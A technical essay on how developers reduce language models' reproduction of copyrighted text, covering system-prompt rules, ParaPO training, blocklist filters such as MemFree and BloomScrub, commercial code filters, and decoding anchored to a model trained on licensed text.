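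The prompt allows Claude to reproduce lyrics and poems first published before 1929, provided Claude knows the date itself and doesn't rely on the user's word. That is cautious even for the United States, where works published in 1929 and 1930 were already in the public domain. The exception doesn't mention prose, so read literally, the prompt would also stop Claude from reciting a page of Dickens. Nor could Claude quote a sentence from the bridge story for the student writing about similes. Under Anthropic's constitution, by contrast, brief quotation can be legitimate.

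The previous model's system prompt did not include the lyrics passage. Willison (2026) points out in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics* that Anthropic added it within days of the news that Sony Music Publishing and Warner Chappell were suing the company over lyrics, and he doubts that this was a coincidence. A company can change a system prompt in a day, while retraining takes far longer, so the prompt is the natural place for an urgent rule.

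In *Highlights from the Claude 4 system prompt*, the programmer Willison (2025) suggests reading system prompts as lists of things a model used to do before it was told not to. On that reading, training alone hadn't stopped Claude from giving out lyrics. Anthropic may also have just wanted a stricter rule than the one it had trained. Outsiders can't easily tell which, especially since Willison found signs of further instructions that Anthropic hadn't published. The published prompt also doesn't cover products that other businesses build on the model with their own instructions.

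### ParaPO: training on the memorised text itself

Refusals don't help when nobody has asked for a protected text. A user who asks for a short story, for example, may get one that contains a memorised paragraph. *ParaPO* (Chen, Brahman and colleagues, 2025), short for paraphrase preference optimisation, addresses this kind of copying.

The researchers start by finding text that the model has memorised. They take a million web documents from a public collection, give the model the first 64 tokens of each and have it generate the next 32. They compare the output with the real continuation using ROUGE-L and keep the 16,000 highest-scoring segments, each 96 tokens long. Each model needs its own set because different models memorise different text.

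A larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, then rewrites each segment, with instructions to keep the meaning and approximate length but use different words. In one published pair, "teaching, discovery and patient care" in a hospital's job advertisement becomes "education, innovation, and healthcare", and the repeated phrase "It is a place where" becomes "This is an environment where", also repeated. The original segment breaks off mid-sentence, and the paraphrase adds an ending.

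The meaning has shifted slightly, since "discovery" isn't quite "innovation", and the structure has hardly changed. This is a close paraphrase like the one in the bridge example, not the summary an assistant should give. ParaPO therefore trains a model to avoid exact wording, but its examples don't teach the model to reorganise facts around a question.

### The preference loss

The final step trains the model on the pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Sharma and colleagues also used. For one pair, the loss is

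loss = −log σ( β log [π_θ(y) / π_ref(y)] − β log [π_θ(x) / π_ref(x)] )

x is the original segment and y is its paraphrase. π_θ(y) is the probability that the model being trained assigns to the whole paraphrase, and π_ref(y) is the probability that the reference model, a frozen copy from before this training, assigns to it. π_θ(x) and π_ref(x) are the corresponding probabilities for the original segment. The logarithms are natural, and β sets how strongly the loss responds to changes from the reference model. The function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ) maps any real number to a value between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the model's weights to reduce the loss.

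At the start, the two models are identical, so both ratios are 1 and both logarithms are 0. The loss is −log σ(0) = −log 0.5, or about 0.69. Suppose that training raises the paraphrase's log probability by 2 and lowers the original's by 10. (The unit is the nat, so a rise of 2 nats makes the paraphrase about 7 times as probable, and a fall of 10 makes the original about 22,000 times less probable.) With the researchers' value of β = 0.1:

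0.1 × 2 − 0.1 × (−10) = 1.2

σ(1.2) ≈ 0.77

loss = −log 0.77 ≈ 0.26

The loss depends only on the gap of 12 nats, so it would be the same if the paraphrase had become 3 nats less probable and the original 15 nats less probable. A low loss therefore doesn't guarantee that the model has become more likely to write the paraphrase.

It doesn't guarantee that the model will stop reciting either. Suppose that each of the original's 96 tokens had a probability of 0.99, so that the segment appeared in about 38% of random samples. If training lowered the segment's log-probability by 10 nats, it would appear in about one in 58,000 samples. But if that drop were spread evenly, each token would still have a probability of about 0.89, and greedy decoding would reproduce the whole segment. Greedy decoding would stop doing so only if training made a different token the most likely one somewhere in the segment.

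ParaPO's loss contains no user request, so it applies to a passage wherever it might appear. ParaPO can therefore affect copying in a story where refusal tuning would have no effect. The loss also does not distinguish between a paragraph from a new novel and the opening of *A Tale of Two Cities*.

### Less copying, and almost no quotations

Chen and colleagues tested ParaPO on text they hadn't used for training. For web pages and books, the copying score is the percentage of prompts where the model's continuation has a ROUGE-L score above 0.5 against the original. For stories, poems and speeches, it is the percentage of 11-grams (runs of eleven words or tokens) that also occur in a large web collection. In the quotation test, the model has to give the openings of public-domain books and poems, and the score is the percentage it gets mostly right.

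The table gives the results for the base model Llama 3.1 8B.

| Version | Web copying | Book copying | Creative writing | Quotation recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 33.4 | 15.6 | 17.3 | 26.5 |
| ParaPO | 21.6 | 1.6 | 12.9 | 1.5 |
| ParaPO on random segments | 24.4 | 12.6 | 15.2 | 15.5 |
| Ordinary training on the paraphrases | 31.9 | 11.8 | 17.8 | 20.0 |
| Unlearning the test books (gradient ascent) | 28.2 | 0.4 | 16.9 | 17.0 |
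| Unlearning the test books (negative preference optimisation) | 28.3 | 0.0 | 17.7 | 17.0 |

ParaPO removed about 90% of the book copying, which the rule forbids, although its training data contained none of the test passages. It also removed about 94% of the quotation recall, which the rule permits. Scores on general tests fell too, from 64.0 to 61.2 for knowledge and from 58.0 to 53.5 for mathematics.

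The random-segment version tested whether a general preference for paraphrases would be enough. It used the same loss, but took segments without checking whether the model had memorised them. Book copying fell only to 12.6. Chen and colleagues suggest that the model can't easily distinguish which text to avoid unless one text in the pair is memorised and the other isn't. Their probability measurements support this. On 10,000 documents outside the training set, most probabilities hardly changed, but many of the passages to which the model had given the highest probability became noticeably less likely.

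Ordinary training on the paraphrases alone tests whether the rejected originals are needed. The model learned to predict the paraphrases, but nothing in the training made the original wording less likely. Copying in creative writing didn't fall at all. A model can learn a paraphrase and still be more likely to produce the original.

The unlearning methods had an advantage on the book test because the researchers had used them to remove the same books from the model. They almost eliminated copying on that test but barely reduced it in creative writing, where ParaPO lowered the score from 17.3 to 12.9. ParaPO is the better choice when a developer doesn't know in advance which texts the model might recite.

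Most of the improvement in creative writing came from long matches. In speeches, the share of 11-grams found on the web fell from 22.3% to 13.7%, but the share of 5-grams barely changed, from 97.9% to 97.5%. Five-word phrases are so common that the high 5-gram share is weak evidence of infringement. Still, Chen and colleagues suspect that the model begins a memorised passage and leaves it only after a fairly long stretch.

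A second base model, Qwen 2.5 7B, showed a similar but smaller effect. Copying in creative writing fell from 15.1 to 10.2, and quotation recall fell from 31.0 to 12.5. Book copying scored only 1.8 before training, so there was little to remove.

### What ordinary assistant training and a prompt already do

The more useful comparison starts from Tulu 3 8B, since a company wouldn't normally release a base model as an assistant. The Allen Institute for AI built Tulu, which is an assistant, from Llama 3.1 8B, using example dialogues, preference pairs and reinforcement learning to make it more useful in general. That training alone lowered book copying from about 16 to 1.2 and roughly halved copying in creative writing, while quotation recall rose slightly, from 26.5 to 28.0.

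Ordinary assistant training thus reduced book copying slightly more than ParaPO did on the base model, without ParaPO's damage to quotations. Some of this may be an effect of the test, because an assistant given a stray piece of a novel may comment on it instead of continuing it, while a direct request for a famous opening gives it a clear task. The model may therefore still have the books' text memorized despite its low book score.

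Chen and colleagues then added a system prompt telling Tulu to write only original content that nobody could find online. The next table compares this prompt with ParaPO. The last two columns show scores for instruction following. IFEval checks whether a model obeys precise instructions, such as a required format, and AlpacaEval 2 compares the overall quality of its answers with another model's.

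| Version of Tulu 3 8B | Web copying | Creative writing | Quotation recall | IFEval | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original assistant | 19.9 | 8.7 | 28.0 | 78.2 | 32.8 |
| With a system prompt against copying | 16.0 | 8.4 | 17.3 | 78.2 | 32.8 |
| ParaPO | 15.7 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 74.3 | 32.6 |
| Switchable ParaPO, copying off | 7.6 | 6.3 | 10.5 | 71.9 | 23.9 |
| Switchable ParaPO, copying on | 16.1 | 8.6 | 27.5 | 76.2 | 34.8 |

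The prompt made almost no difference to creative writing, and it reduced the model's quotation recall by more than a third. On web text, it did about as well as plain ParaPO. Other models have responded differently to such instructions. CopyBench found no benefit for the base version of Llama 3 70B, while Aerni and colleagues found large reductions in copying for Llama assistants in everyday writing tests. A developer should therefore measure the effect on their own model, including on its quotations.

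### A switch for permitted quotation

To get the quotations back, Chen and colleagues trained a version with two system prompts, "Copying: Yes" and "Copying: No", assigning one at random to each pair. The paraphrase was still the chosen text under "No", but under "Yes" they made the memorised original the chosen text, so the model learned to prefer it.

With only these pairs, the "No" setting cut web copying to 0.1, but quotation recall fell to zero and the AlpacaEval score dropped from 32.8 to 5.2. The researchers then made half of the training data ordinary preference pairs from Tulu's own training, which produced the switchable version in the table. With copying on, this version recalled 27.5% of the quotations, almost as many as the original assistant. With copying off, its web copying was 7.6, less than half the level with the system prompt alone.

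In the "No" setting, IFEval scores still fell by about six points and AlpacaEval scores by about nine, so users would get noticeably worse answers whenever the developer turned copying off. The switch was also only partly effective, because the model kept about a third of its quotation recall in that setting.

The result is good evidence that training can suppress wording without erasing it, because the same weights produced the quotations again when the prompt changed. But the "Yes" setting permits quoting both public-domain text, such as Keats, and copyrighted text, such as this year's number one hit, so an assistant would need another component to check each request before choosing the setting. The copyright search by Sharma and colleagues could in principle do this, though neither group tested the combination.

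### Where the evidence runs out

Chen and colleagues tested models of at most eight billion parameters. Their results may not carry over to larger models, which memorise more, so ParaPO would have more to suppress. The two fixed prompts are also much simpler than a real system prompt, which may run to thousands of words and express a permission in many ways.

ParaPO does little to reduce the copying of plots and characters. On CopyBench, Tulu's rate of copying events fell from 2.0% to 1.2%, but its rate of copying characters rose from 5.9% to 6.4%. This is unsurprising, since a paraphrase that keeps every event counts as the preferred answer in training.

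The largest gap is that Chen and colleagues don't report whether training affected the model's recall of facts from the texts whose wording it learned to avoid. The general knowledge test covers subjects such as history and medicine, so a small fall in that score doesn't show whether the model retained those facts. A model trained this way might still answer that the Harrow Bridge repairs should last until March, or it might have become less likely to produce the date as well as the sentence that contained it. A developer could find out by asking the model questions about the 16,000 training segments before and after ParaPO, and could also check the generated paraphrases for errors before training on them.

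## Blocking or rewriting output that matches a protected text

Training methods like ParaPO make recitation less likely but can't guarantee that it never happens. A program that checks every answer against a blocklist can guarantee this, at least for exact copying. The check has to be fast because the list may hold millions of articles. The program then has to remove the copied wording without distorting the facts.

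### Looking up text in a Bloom filter

A Bloom filter is a compact way to check whether a list contains a given piece of text. It consists of a long row of bits, all 0 at first, and several hash functions, say seven. Each hash function turns text into a number that looks random but is always the same for the same text, and that number picks a position in the row. To add a run of words to the list, the program computes its seven positions and sets those bits to 1. To look up a run, it computes the run's positions and checks those bits. If any of them is 0, the run is not on the list. If all seven are 1, the run is probably on the list, but other entries may have set those bits by coincidence.

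A Bloom filter therefore has no false negatives but some false positives. With b bits per item and k hash functions, the false-positive rate is about

(1 − e^(−k/b))ᵏ

With 10 bits per stored item and 7 hash functions, about half the bits are 1. The chance that all seven bits checked for an item that was never stored are 1 is therefore 0.503⁷, or about 0.8%.

Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, built such a filter for the Pile, a public training dataset of about 800 gigabytes. Storing every ten-token sequence would have taken 40.5 gigabytes, but storing only the sequences that recur, which a model is most likely to memorise, took 1.6 gigabytes. One processor core made 10,000 lookups in about 50 milliseconds.

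*Certified Mitigation of Worst-Case LLM Copyright Infringement* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) finds longer quotes by recording every 25-character window of every protected article, moving along one character at a time, and then looking up every 25-character window of the answer. When k windows in a row match, the program joins them into one quote of 25 + k − 1 characters.

The light edit of the bridge story ("a repair crew found a crack as long as a man's arm in the east pylon") shares 54 consecutive characters with the original, from the space before "crew" through "east". This stretch contains 30 overlapping windows of 25 characters each. The words "at dusk on Tuesday, after a", with the spaces around them, make a second quote of 29 characters. The filter can't detect "The Harrow Bridge" because it is shorter than one window.

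Joining windows also limits false alarms, since an entirely false quote of 50 characters would need 26 false matches in a row. But the filter doesn't record where a window came from, so a joined quote may combine overlapping pieces of different articles.

### MemFree: blocking one token at a time

Ippolito and colleagues' method, MemFree, filters each token during decoding. If a token would complete a listed run, MemFree sets its probability to zero, so the model outputs the next most probable token.

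Suppose the filter stores every six-word sequence in the bridge story, each word is one token, and the model has memorised the story. The table starts after the model has written "The Harrow Bridge shut at".

| Model's first choice | Run it would complete | Listed? | Word written |
|---|---|---|---|
| dusk | The Harrow Bridge shut at dusk | Yes | nightfall |
| on | Harrow Bridge shut at nightfall on | No | on |
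| Tuesday, after, a, maintenance | Four runs, all containing "nightfall" | No | The same four words |
| crew | on Tuesday after a maintenance crew | Yes | team |
| found | Tuesday after a maintenance team found | No | found |

A filter that blocks six-word runs from the protected text misses a copy in which every sixth word is changed, because each run then includes a changed word. The model can therefore reproduce five of every six words, or nine of every ten tokens with the ten-token runs that Ippolito and colleagues used.

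When the filter blocks a word, the model sometimes substitutes a misspelling or slight variant instead of a synonym, and any reader would still recognise the passage. After "The California Department of Fish and", the filter rejected "Wildlife" and then "Game", which was in the department's former name, so the model wrote "Wild" followed by "ife", producing "Wildife". In other outputs, "Quarter" became "quarter", "claim" became "claims", and "reckoned with" became "reckon with". Zhang and colleagues found a hurricane report in which the main change was an extra space.

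MemFree prevents nearly all exact copying, which is what it was designed to do. The open model GPT-Neo 6B exactly reproduced more than 12,000 of 30,000 test passages without MemFree and only four with it, and those four were too rare in the Pile to be in the filter. But the outputs with MemFree still scored about 0.6 on average on BLEU, which measures shared short runs of words on a scale from 0 to 1. Ippolito and colleagues treated anything above 0.75 as memorised.

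### R-CAD: steering away from a retrieved text

Reversed context-aware decoding, or R-CAD, changes the score of every candidate token instead of blocking individual ones. It reverses an earlier technique that makes a model rely more on a document in its prompt. At each step, the program computes

p(y) = softmax[(1 + α) × logit(y | x) − α × logit(y | c, x)]

Here y is a candidate token, x is the prompt and the answer so far, and c is the protected passage. A logit is the model's raw score for a token, and softmax converts the scores into probabilities. The weight α sets how strongly the method steers the output away from the passage.

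Suppose α is 1 and the model has just written "shut at". Without the article in the prompt, "dusk" has a logit of 6 and "nightfall" has 5. With the article, "dusk" rises to 10 and "nightfall" falls to 4. The adjusted scores are 2 × 6 − 10 = 2 for "dusk" and 2 × 5 − 4 = 6 for "nightfall", which makes "nightfall" about 55 times as probable as "dusk".

R-CAD's formula does not distinguish facts from phrasing, so it treats both the same way. If the model were choosing between "March" and "April" as the month when repairs should end, the article would make "March" more probable because it is correct. R-CAD would therefore penalise "March" and favour the wrong month.

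R-CAD also needs the protected text. Wei and colleagues keep the blocklisted works in a searchable store and retrieve the passage whose embedding is closest to the user's request. If the search finds the wrong passage, the right one isn't protected. The model has to score each token twice, with and without the passage. The method can't help when a search tool has already put a protected article in the prompt, because both logits then reflect the article and the subtraction returns the original score.

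The adjustment can also damage ordinary prose. Zhang and colleagues report outputs with missing spaces, such as "windsstrengthened", and strings that aren't words. When they raised α from 1 to 3 to reduce copying further, the answers' relevance fell from 2.6 to 2.1 on a five-point scale.

### BloomScrub: rewriting the whole answer

Zhang and colleagues' own method, BloomScrub, lets the model finish its answer before changing anything.

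1. The program looks up every 25-character window of the answer and joins the matches into quotes.
2. If the longest quote is below a chosen threshold, such as 50 characters, the user gets the answer.
3. Otherwise, a second model paraphrases the answer. Its instructions include the longest quote and tell it to rewrite that part completely.
4. The program checks the new version and repeats the process, with a limit of five rewrites.
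5. If a long quote still remains, the program can abstain, which means replacing the answer with a one-line refusal.

Because the second model rewrites whole sentences, the result doesn't have MemFree's misspellings. The method also needs only the finished text, so a business could add it to a commercial model whose token probabilities it can't see.

For the main test, Zhang and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to memorise 28,000 *New York Times* articles (NewsSpan) and, separately, 10,000 CNN articles (NewsQA). They then gave it the first 200 tokens of each article to continue. An ordinary copy of Llama 3.1 8B did the rewriting.

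The table shows the longest run of characters that any answer shared with the real continuation. Faithfulness is a judge model's score, from 1 to 5, for how well the answers matched the article's information. The last measure, in percent, compares the model's answers to factual questions with the correct answers. BloomScrub ran without abstention.

| Method | NewsSpan: longest copied run | NewsSpan: faithfulness | NewsSpan: questions | NewsQA: longest copied run | NewsQA: faithfulness | NewsQA: questions |
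|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 542 | 2.2 | 47.9 | 314 | 2.8 | 27.7 |
| System prompt | 542 | 2.3 | 44.2 | 575 | 2.6 | 27.4 |
| MemFree | 73 | 2.0 | 45.0 | 164 | 2.7 | 25.8 |
| R-CAD | 291 | 2.0 | 47.9 | 218 | 2.4 | 27.7 |
| BloomScrub | 54 | 2.1 | 47.8 | 50 | 2.5 | 27.7 |

BloomScrub had the shortest worst-case run of copied text on both sets. The system prompt didn't shorten the worst case, and on NewsQA the longest run was much longer with it than without it. R-CAD did better on average than in the worst case. In pairwise comparisons on several similarity measures, its NewsQA answers won 65% of the time, compared with 53% for BloomScrub.

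The losses in faithfulness look small, but the unprotected model was continuing articles from memory and already got a lot wrong, so there was little accuracy to lose. The question scores show that the model can still recall the facts, but they don't show that rewriting preserves them, because the correct answers for NewsSpan are two or three words long and leave BloomScrub almost nothing to rewrite.

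An example in the BloomScrub paper shows how facts can get lost in rewriting. The draft was about Ali Hassan al-Majeed, the Iraqi official known as "Chemical Ali", and attributed the delay in his execution to political rather than legal reasons. After two rewrites, the text called him a "chemical engineer" and attributed the delay to complex trials and the need for thorough investigations. The program had flagged a phrase about a poison gas attack, and the rewriting model left out the attack and its 5,000 deaths. The final version would still pass a copying check, so a developer who uses BloomScrub should also compare its claims with those in the draft, especially names, numbers and reasons.

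### What the certificate covers

With the threshold at 50, rewriting alone left a longer quote in 10.9% of NewsSpan answers and 5.6% of NewsQA answers (16.8% and 12.1% when the instructions didn't name the quote). Abstention reduced both rates to zero, but at least that share of users would have received a refusal. Average relevance fell from 2.9 to 2.6 on NewsSpan and from 3.3 to 3.1 on NewsQA.

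Zhang and colleagues call the result certified because, with abstention on, no answer contains an unbroken run of more than 50 characters from any text on the blocklist, ignoring differences in capitals, punctuation and spacing. The matching has no false negatives, so every window of a listed quote matches and the program always finds the whole quote. The guarantee doesn't depend on how well the second model rewrites.

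The filter doesn't catch close paraphrase. In the close paraphrase of the bridge story, the longest run shared with the original is 38 characters (" the back roads, all 22 miles of them."), so the answer would pass without a rewrite. An answer could also contain dozens of 40-character quotes, or retell a novel scene by scene, and still pass. The filter doesn't protect works that aren't on its list.

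### Filters in commercial products

According to GitHub's documentation, Copilot's filter checks suggestions against an index of all public repositories on GitHub. The index excludes private repositories and code published elsewhere, and GitHub refreshes it every few months. The filter finds matches in less than 1% of suggestions. Users can choose to allow or block matching suggestions in their GitHub settings.

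Near matches can still get through. In 2022, Ippolito and colleagues tested Copilot with its filter on by giving it the beginnings of widely copied texts. Copilot continued a standard software licence with a few misspellings and changed capitals, which were enough to pass the filter.

GitHub introduced blocking in June 2022. That November, *Preview* (2022) acknowledged that blocking didn't suit every use and announced an alternative that shows users the suggestion and where the same code appears. Users who allow matches now get a link to each source and the name of its licence, if GitHub can find one. This makes sense for open-source code, because many licences permit copying on conditions such as giving credit. *Generative Code Assistance* likewise says that Google's coding features cite a web page when they quote it at length, and that the user is responsible for complying with any licence.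 A citation would help much less with a song lyric, because crediting the songwriter doesn't give anyone permission to reproduce it.

Copilot's "Block" setting doesn't apply to every feature. According to GitHub's *Copilot coding agent supports code referencing* (2026), the agent that writes code in the background ignores the setting and only highlights matches in its session log. A company that relies on the setting therefore has to check which features it covers.

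Google says far less about the filter on its Gemini models. When the filter acts, it stops generation and returns the code RECITATION. Google Cloud defines this as a stop for potential copyright violations, while Google's *Troubleshooting guide* says only that the output "may resemble certain data". Neither explains which texts the filter covers or how long a match has to be. The guide advises developers to make their prompts more distinctive and to raise the temperature, a setting that makes the model choose less probable tokens more often. That may move the output away from a memorised passage, but it also makes errors more likely when the task requires exact text.

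A filter that blocks matching output can also block text that the user has the right to reproduce. In *Encountering the finishReason*, a post on a Google forum, a developer describes using Gemini to extract text from documents that the company has permission to reproduce. The filter kept stopping the output, sometimes with a link to the same text on the open web, and telling the model about the permission didn't help. In *finishReason*, Daniel reports the same problem with a legal assistant that summarises contracts, leases and court reports uploaded by its users. One summary stopped after 347 tokens, and the users saw only a generic error. These are individual complaints, so they don't show how often the filter makes such mistakes, but they show how it can disrupt work when it stops an answer partway and offers neither a rewrite nor a way to record permission.

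### Names, stock phrases and permitted quotations

A short window inevitably matches expressions that nobody owns. Ippolito and colleagues looked for listed ten-token runs in the reference answers to standard tests and found "Paris Saint-Germain F.C." and the full titles of American statutes. Among reference summaries of congressional bills, 88.6% contained at least one listed run, so a model using MemFree couldn't have reproduced them exactly. The problem is worse in other languages. GPT-Neo's vocabulary is built around English and splits common Russian words into several tokens, so ten tokens of Russian cover very little text. In one Russian test, 42.9% of all ten-token runs matched the filter. Counting characters or words would avoid this distortion.

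When Copilot writes routine code, a match with public code is poor evidence that it copied anyone. For example, GitHub tells users to check that source links are working by starting a function called "fizzBuzz". Copilot's completion typically matches public code because thousands of programmers have written this beginners' exercise in nearly the same way.

BloomScrub handles names better than MemFree because the rewriting model can leave them unchanged. Many of the long quotes that remained after rewriting contained names such as "The Fundamentalist Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints", which has 62 characters. But if abstention is on and the threshold is 50 characters, an answer that gives the church's full name becomes a refusal. A developer can exempt a list of names or raise the threshold to 100 characters. Rewriting alone almost always kept quotes within that limit.

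The rule proposed earlier lets an assistant quote the bridge story's opening sentence to a student writing about similes, but at 126 characters the sentence would trigger a rewrite, which could misquote it. The program should therefore exempt text in quotation marks up to the rule's limit and check that it matches the source exactly. It should also exempt passages that the user pasted in for editing or translation, but not articles that a search tool fetched.

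### Who maintains the blocklist

Wei and colleagues found that no method they tested did well on every measure. They assume that copyright owners would ask developers to block particular works, which protects owners who know they can ask and have the means to do so. A developer can instead put its entire training collection on the blocklist. This also covers authors who never ask, but such a collection includes statutes, public-domain novels and Wikipedia. Ippolito and colleagues suggest leaving out sources the developer considers acceptable to reproduce.

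Protected books can contain public-domain text. If a developer added all of Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power* to the filter's list, the filter would also block the lines that Coates quotes from the King James Bible. The developer therefore has to remove public-domain passages from each work before adding it.

A developer can easily add a work to a Bloom filter but can't easily remove one, because its bits may also belong to other entries. When a newspaper signs a licence or a copyright expires, the developer has to rebuild the filter. With a separate filter for each publisher, the developer could switch one off, but an article that two newspapers printed would still match the other's filter. A Bloom filter also can't identify which work matched, so applying a particular licence's terms requires an index that records sources, like GitHub's.

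One organisation could maintain such an index for many developers. GitHub already offers its code matching to other companies' AI tools. Code suits this arrangement because so much of it is public and in one place. Books and paywalled articles are scattered and not public, and publishers may not want to hand over their archives for indexing. A publisher could instead build a Bloom filter itself and share that without sharing readable text.

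Some researchers want to do without a blocklist. In *SCOPE*, Zhang, Hu and Wan (2025) object that blocklists complicate deployment and can miss paraphrased copying. Their method finds patterns in the model's internal activity associated with copyrighted text and suppresses them as the model writes. Decoding with a second model trained on licensed text also avoids using a blocklist. But without one, a developer can't promise an author that the assistant will never reproduce more than 50 characters of a particular book.

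## Limiting copying with a second model trained on licensed text

A blocklist protects only the works on it. Developers can limit copying without a list by using a second language model trained only on public-domain and openly licensed text. The bridge story isn't in that model's training data, so the model has almost no chance of reproducing it. If software keeps the main model's output statistically close to what the second model would write, the main model also becomes very unlikely to reproduce the story.

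The licensed model would make a poor assistant by itself because it was trained on much less text than the main model. The developer has to decide how far the main model's output may depart from the licensed model's. A tighter limit reduces copying of the reporter's sentences but passes more of the licensed model's factual mistakes on to users.

### Measuring how far apart two models are

The usual measure is Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two models p and q it is

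D(p ‖ q) = Σ p(y) × log [p(y) / q(y)]

where the sum runs over every possible output y. The logarithm measures how much more probable y is under p than under q, and the formula averages this over the outputs that p produces. The result is 0 if the models give identical probabilities, and it is large if p often writes things that q almost never would. Natural logarithms give the answer in nats, the unit used earlier for ParaPO.

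Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, built a definition of copyright protection on this measure. They started from the American rule that a plaintiff must show both substantial similarity and access to the work. Two poets who independently write the same poem don't infringe each other's copyright. So for each protected work C, they imagine a "safe" model whose training data didn't include C. A model p is near access-free, with budget K, if for every such work and every prompt x

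D(p(· | x) ‖ safe(· | x)) ≤ K

The definition works best with a stricter measure, the maximum divergence, which takes the largest value of the logarithm instead of the average. With that measure, p can be at most e^K times as likely as the safe model to produce a given output, or any output from a given group. If the safe model has a 10⁻⁴⁰ chance of writing a certain paragraph and K is 20 nats, p's chance of writing it is at most about 5 × 10⁻³².

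Ordinary KL divergence gives a weaker guarantee because it averages the log ratio of the two models' probabilities, and that average can stay small even if the model occasionally copies. Suppose p recites that paragraph in 1% of its answers and otherwise behaves exactly like the safe model. The KL divergence is still less than 0.9 nats. The KL bound of Vyas and colleagues therefore also requires that the log ratio is rarely far from its average.

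The definition allows copying from the prompt. If a user pastes in an article and asks the model to repeat it, the safe model would do so too, so p can repeat it without exceeding the budget. Vyas and colleagues compare this to pasting text into a word processor. This works for a user who wants a text translated or spell-checked, but it also means the definition doesn't limit copying from articles that a search tool adds to the prompt.

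Training a separate safe model for every protected work would be prohibitively expensive. Vyas and colleagues instead split the training data in two and train a model on each half, so that a work in one half is absent from the other model's training data. They also suggest training a safe model on a small collection that people have carefully checked for licensing.

### Anchored Decoding, one token at a time

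*Anchored Decoding* (He, Hayase and colleagues, 2026) uses a single licensed model and applies the limit as the main model writes. The developer chooses a budget of k nats per token, so an answer of up to T tokens has a total budget K = kT. For each token, the program does the following.

1. It gets the probabilities of every possible next token from both models.
2. It works out how much budget is available.
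3. If the main model's probabilities are within budget, it uses them unchanged. Otherwise it finds the permitted distribution closest to them.
4. It samples a token and records how much divergence the step used.

The closest permitted distribution is always a weighted geometric mean of the two models' probabilities:

p*(y) = p_main(y)ʷ × p_licensed(y)¹⁻ʷ / Z

The weight w lies between 0 (the licensed model alone) and 1 (the main model alone), and Z rescales the results so they add up to 1. The program solves for the largest w the budget allows.

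Suppose the text so far is "The Harrow Bridge shut at" and, to keep the sums short, only two words can follow. The main model gives the memorised word "dusk" a probability of 0.98 and "nightfall" 0.02. The licensed model gives "dusk" 0.02 and "nightfall" 0.98. With equal weights, both words get √(0.98 × 0.02) = 0.14, which rescales to 0.5 each. The step uses

0.5 × ln(0.5 / 0.02) + 0.5 × ln(0.5 / 0.98) ≈ 1.27 nats

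Using the main model's probabilities would have given a divergence of 3.74 nats. Over 50 such tokens, the main model alone would recite the passage about 36% of the time (0.98⁵⁰), while the equal mix would do so with a probability below 10⁻¹⁵ (0.5⁵⁰).

This protection depends on random sampling. A slightly larger budget of 1.5 nats would raise the probability of "dusk" to about 0.56, and greedy decoding would choose it every time. The same budget also allows more copying under KL divergence than under the maximum divergence, where 1.27 nats would give "dusk" a probability of at most 0.02 × e^1.27, or about 0.07. He and colleagues tested a version with the stricter measure and found a better balance between fluency and copying, but worse factual accuracy.

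### Saved budget and the initial deduction

The two models assign similar probabilities to most tokens in ordinary prose, so a fixed budget of k per token would often go unused. Anchored Decoding carries the unused part forward to later tokens. The budget for the next token is k times the number of tokens so far, including the next one, minus the total already used, or zero if the result is negative.

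Suppose k is 1.5 and the first five tokens each use 0.1 nats. The sixth has 6 × 1.5 − 0.5 = 8.5 nats available. If a memorised passage starts there, with the probabilities in the example above, its first three tokens use 3.74 nats each and pass unchanged. The fourth has only about 1.8 nats available, so the program has to mix in the licensed model.

Copying three tokens of a famous novel does little harm, but copying tends to start early. When He and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 70B the beginnings of passages from protected books, most of the copied runs began near the start of the output. The program therefore also deducts from the budget before the first token, based on the prompt. For each token of the prompt, it computes the logarithm of the ratio of the main model's probability to the licensed model's. It then deducts the average of the five largest positive values. The opening of a well-known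 novel contains tokens that the main model predicts far better than the licensed one, so the deduction is large. If the deduction is 6 nats and k is 1.5, the licensed model alone chooses the first four tokens.

### Two earlier ways to combine models

*Copyright-Protected Language Generation via Adaptive Model Fusion* (Abad, Donhauser and colleagues, 2024) introduces CP-Fuse, which combines two models whose training sets have no protected work in common and needs no licensed model. It also takes a weighted geometric mean, but it sets the weights from the text so far, giving more weight to the model under which that text is less probable. If one model has memorised the bridge story and starts to reproduce it, the weight shifts to the other until the text is about equally probable under both. A simpler version keeps the weights fixed and equal, and Abad and colleagues show an output from it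 in which one model kept dominating.

CP-Fuse reduced copying by a factor of more than 25 in tests on models that had each been deliberately overtrained with 50 passes over 3,000 texts. Keeping the two models' training texts separate is difficult. Widely quoted novels appear all over the web, and a developer who buys or downloads two finished models usually can't find out what either was trained on.

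TokenSwap, introduced by Prashant, Ponkshe and Salimi (2025) in *A Lightweight Method to Disrupt Memorized Sequences in LLMs*, relies on the second model's small size instead. Models with fewer than 100 million parameters memorise very little but can handle grammar. TokenSwap uses one to divide probability among a list of common grammatical words, such as "the", "after" and "which". The main model still sets the combined probability of the listed words and the probability of every other word.

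Ten of the 25 words in the bridge story's opening are on He and colleagues' list of 110 words whose probabilities TokenSwap can change. It could turn "after" into "when", for instance, and the main model might then continue differently. "Dusk" and "crack" keep their probabilities, as do the names and numbers. That helps with factual accuracy, but the reporter's most distinctive words stay as likely as before unless an earlier change has altered the context.

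Prashant and colleagues prove that the chance of extracting a memorised passage of l tokens by greedy decoding is at most

e^(−γ(1 − β)l)

Here γ is the share of tokens on the list, and β is the most probable listed word's average share of the listed words' total probability. If γ is 0.4 and β is 0.75, the bound is 0.7% for 50 tokens and 0.005% for 100. The proof treats each listed word as an independent chance to depart from the memorised text. In tests on Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3 8B, the method reduced verbatim output by up to a factor of ten.

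### Results for six pairs of models

He and colleagues combined three main models (Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen 2.5 72B and Llama 4 Scout) with two licensed ones, TinyComma 1.8B and Comma 7B. They trained TinyComma themselves on 169.5 billion tokens from the Common Pile, a collection of public-domain and openly licensed text. To measure copying, they had each pair continue passages from 16 protected novels. They then calculated the normalised copying reduction:

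(main model's score − method's score) / (main model's score − licensed model's score)

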